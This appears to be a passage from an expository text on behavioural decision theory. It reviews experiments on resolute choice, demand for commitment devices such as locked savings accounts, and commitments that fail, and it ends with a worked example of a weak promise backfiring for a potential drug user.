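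Georgalos could see more of people's plans than Hey and Panaccione could. Hey and Panaccione's participants first divided their money only between left and right, so the researchers had to infer the rest of the plan. Georgalos's participants divided their tokens among all the final outcomes at the start, and those who were resolute only had to leave the remaining tokens where they were. The small number of resolute choosers he found is therefore hard to dismiss. But Georgalos used different models of how people deal with unknown chances, so the shares of each type of chooser in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

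### Resolve or stable preferences

Experimenters see only what a person chooses, so they can't observe whether someone who carries out her plan overcame a contrary preference or never had one. They call her resolute if her first ranking explains her later choices better than a fresh ranking would, and if that first ranking doesn't fit expected utility.

It is hard to tell from noisy answers whether someone is resolute. Hey and Panaccione point out that a person may simply divide her money in proportion to the chances. Her choices then match those of one kind of expected utility maximiser, and she can keep to her plans without any resolve. A person who counts the risks she has already borne, as Machina suggests, would look resolute in these experiments, although she follows her plan because she still prefers it.

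Asking people about their plans doesn't solve the problem. Hey and Lotito note that a player has no reason to answer honestly unless the experimenter holds her to her answer, which would turn the task into precommitment. Being asked might also make her think she should have a plan.

Even if all the labels were right, these players had little to resist, and someone who can stick to a division of €40 for a minute may still be unable to resist a drug. The Bari students earned about €7 on average, and most of the trees had only two stages. The York students also spent 15 minutes bidding and practising on each set of four trees, which Hey and Lotito suspect helped them form a plan and keep to it.

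If some of these people really were resolute, then the view that nobody can carry out a plan she would rather abandon is false. Doing so could still be irrational, as Gustafsson objects, because the fact that people follow a strategy doesn't make it rational, any more than the 25 naive students in York make naive choice rational. Hey and Panaccione suggest that governments may have less need to intervene if most people are resolute, but only if people's first preferences are their true ones, and they say nobody knows whether that's true.

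### Asking for restraint

People who accept a restriction on their own later choices give clearer evidence of foresight. Strotz may have been one of them. Chesterley (2015), in *Optimal Policy and Inconsistent Preferences*, repeats a report that when Strotz was president of Northwestern University, he had the university pay his salary in twelve monthly instalments so that he wouldn't have to save for the summer.

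In his own experiment, Chesterley had some participants eat a piece of chocolate before the experiment began. He found some evidence that this made dieters eat more chocolate afterwards, even though they hadn't chosen to eat the first piece. Like the potential addict, a dieter who foresees this has a reason to refuse the first piece. But the first piece may not have changed anyone's tastes. Chesterley mentions, for example, that people may mind getting sticky hands, and once their hands are sticky they have less reason to avoid another piece.

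In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to test whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28%) opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group, although most of those who received it had turned it down.

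In an earlier survey, some women were more patient when choosing between two future dates than when choosing between now and later. These women were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they had present bias and knew it. But a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for money, and a client can want that without expecting her own preferences to change. The clients who refused were not necessarily naive either, since some may have had no trouble saving.

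*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) measured reversals and the demand for commitment in the same people. In the study, 80 students divided tedious work, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. They gave the first date about 9% more work when they decided in advance. The estimated $\beta$ was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money, which fits the pattern across studies.

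The students were later offered a commitment that would make their advance decisions more likely to count than their decisions on the day. When it was free, 59% accepted it. That share alone is weak evidence that they knew about their present bias, because someone who doesn't care either way might accept a free offer. But students with stronger present bias about work were more likely to accept, which suggests that many of them did know. Hardly anyone would pay even a small amount for the commitment, which suggests that few thought the bias would do them much harm.

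### Commitments that fail

A person can foresee that she will be tempted and still underestimate how strongly. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied another savings plan in the Philippines, in which clients promised to pay in regular instalments. Each client chose her own plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients who signed up broke their plans and paid the penalty.

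John suggests that many clients had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Clients who seemed most aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up for the plan and less likely to break it. Some clients may instead have broken the plan because of an unexpected expense, but they would still have been better off without the penalty.

The drug user's promise to her friend shows how a weak commitment can do more harm than none. At node 2 she will value carrying on at 8 and stopping at 5. Suppose she foresees the change but expects to value carrying on at only 6. With no way to commit herself, she would expect to carry on, so she would refuse the drug. Instead she promises to give her friend something worth 2 if she carries on, expects this to make her stop, and takes the drug. At node 2, carrying on is still worth 6 to her after subtracting what she must give her friend,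 so she carries on. A naive user would also have become addicted, but wouldn't have owed her friend anything.
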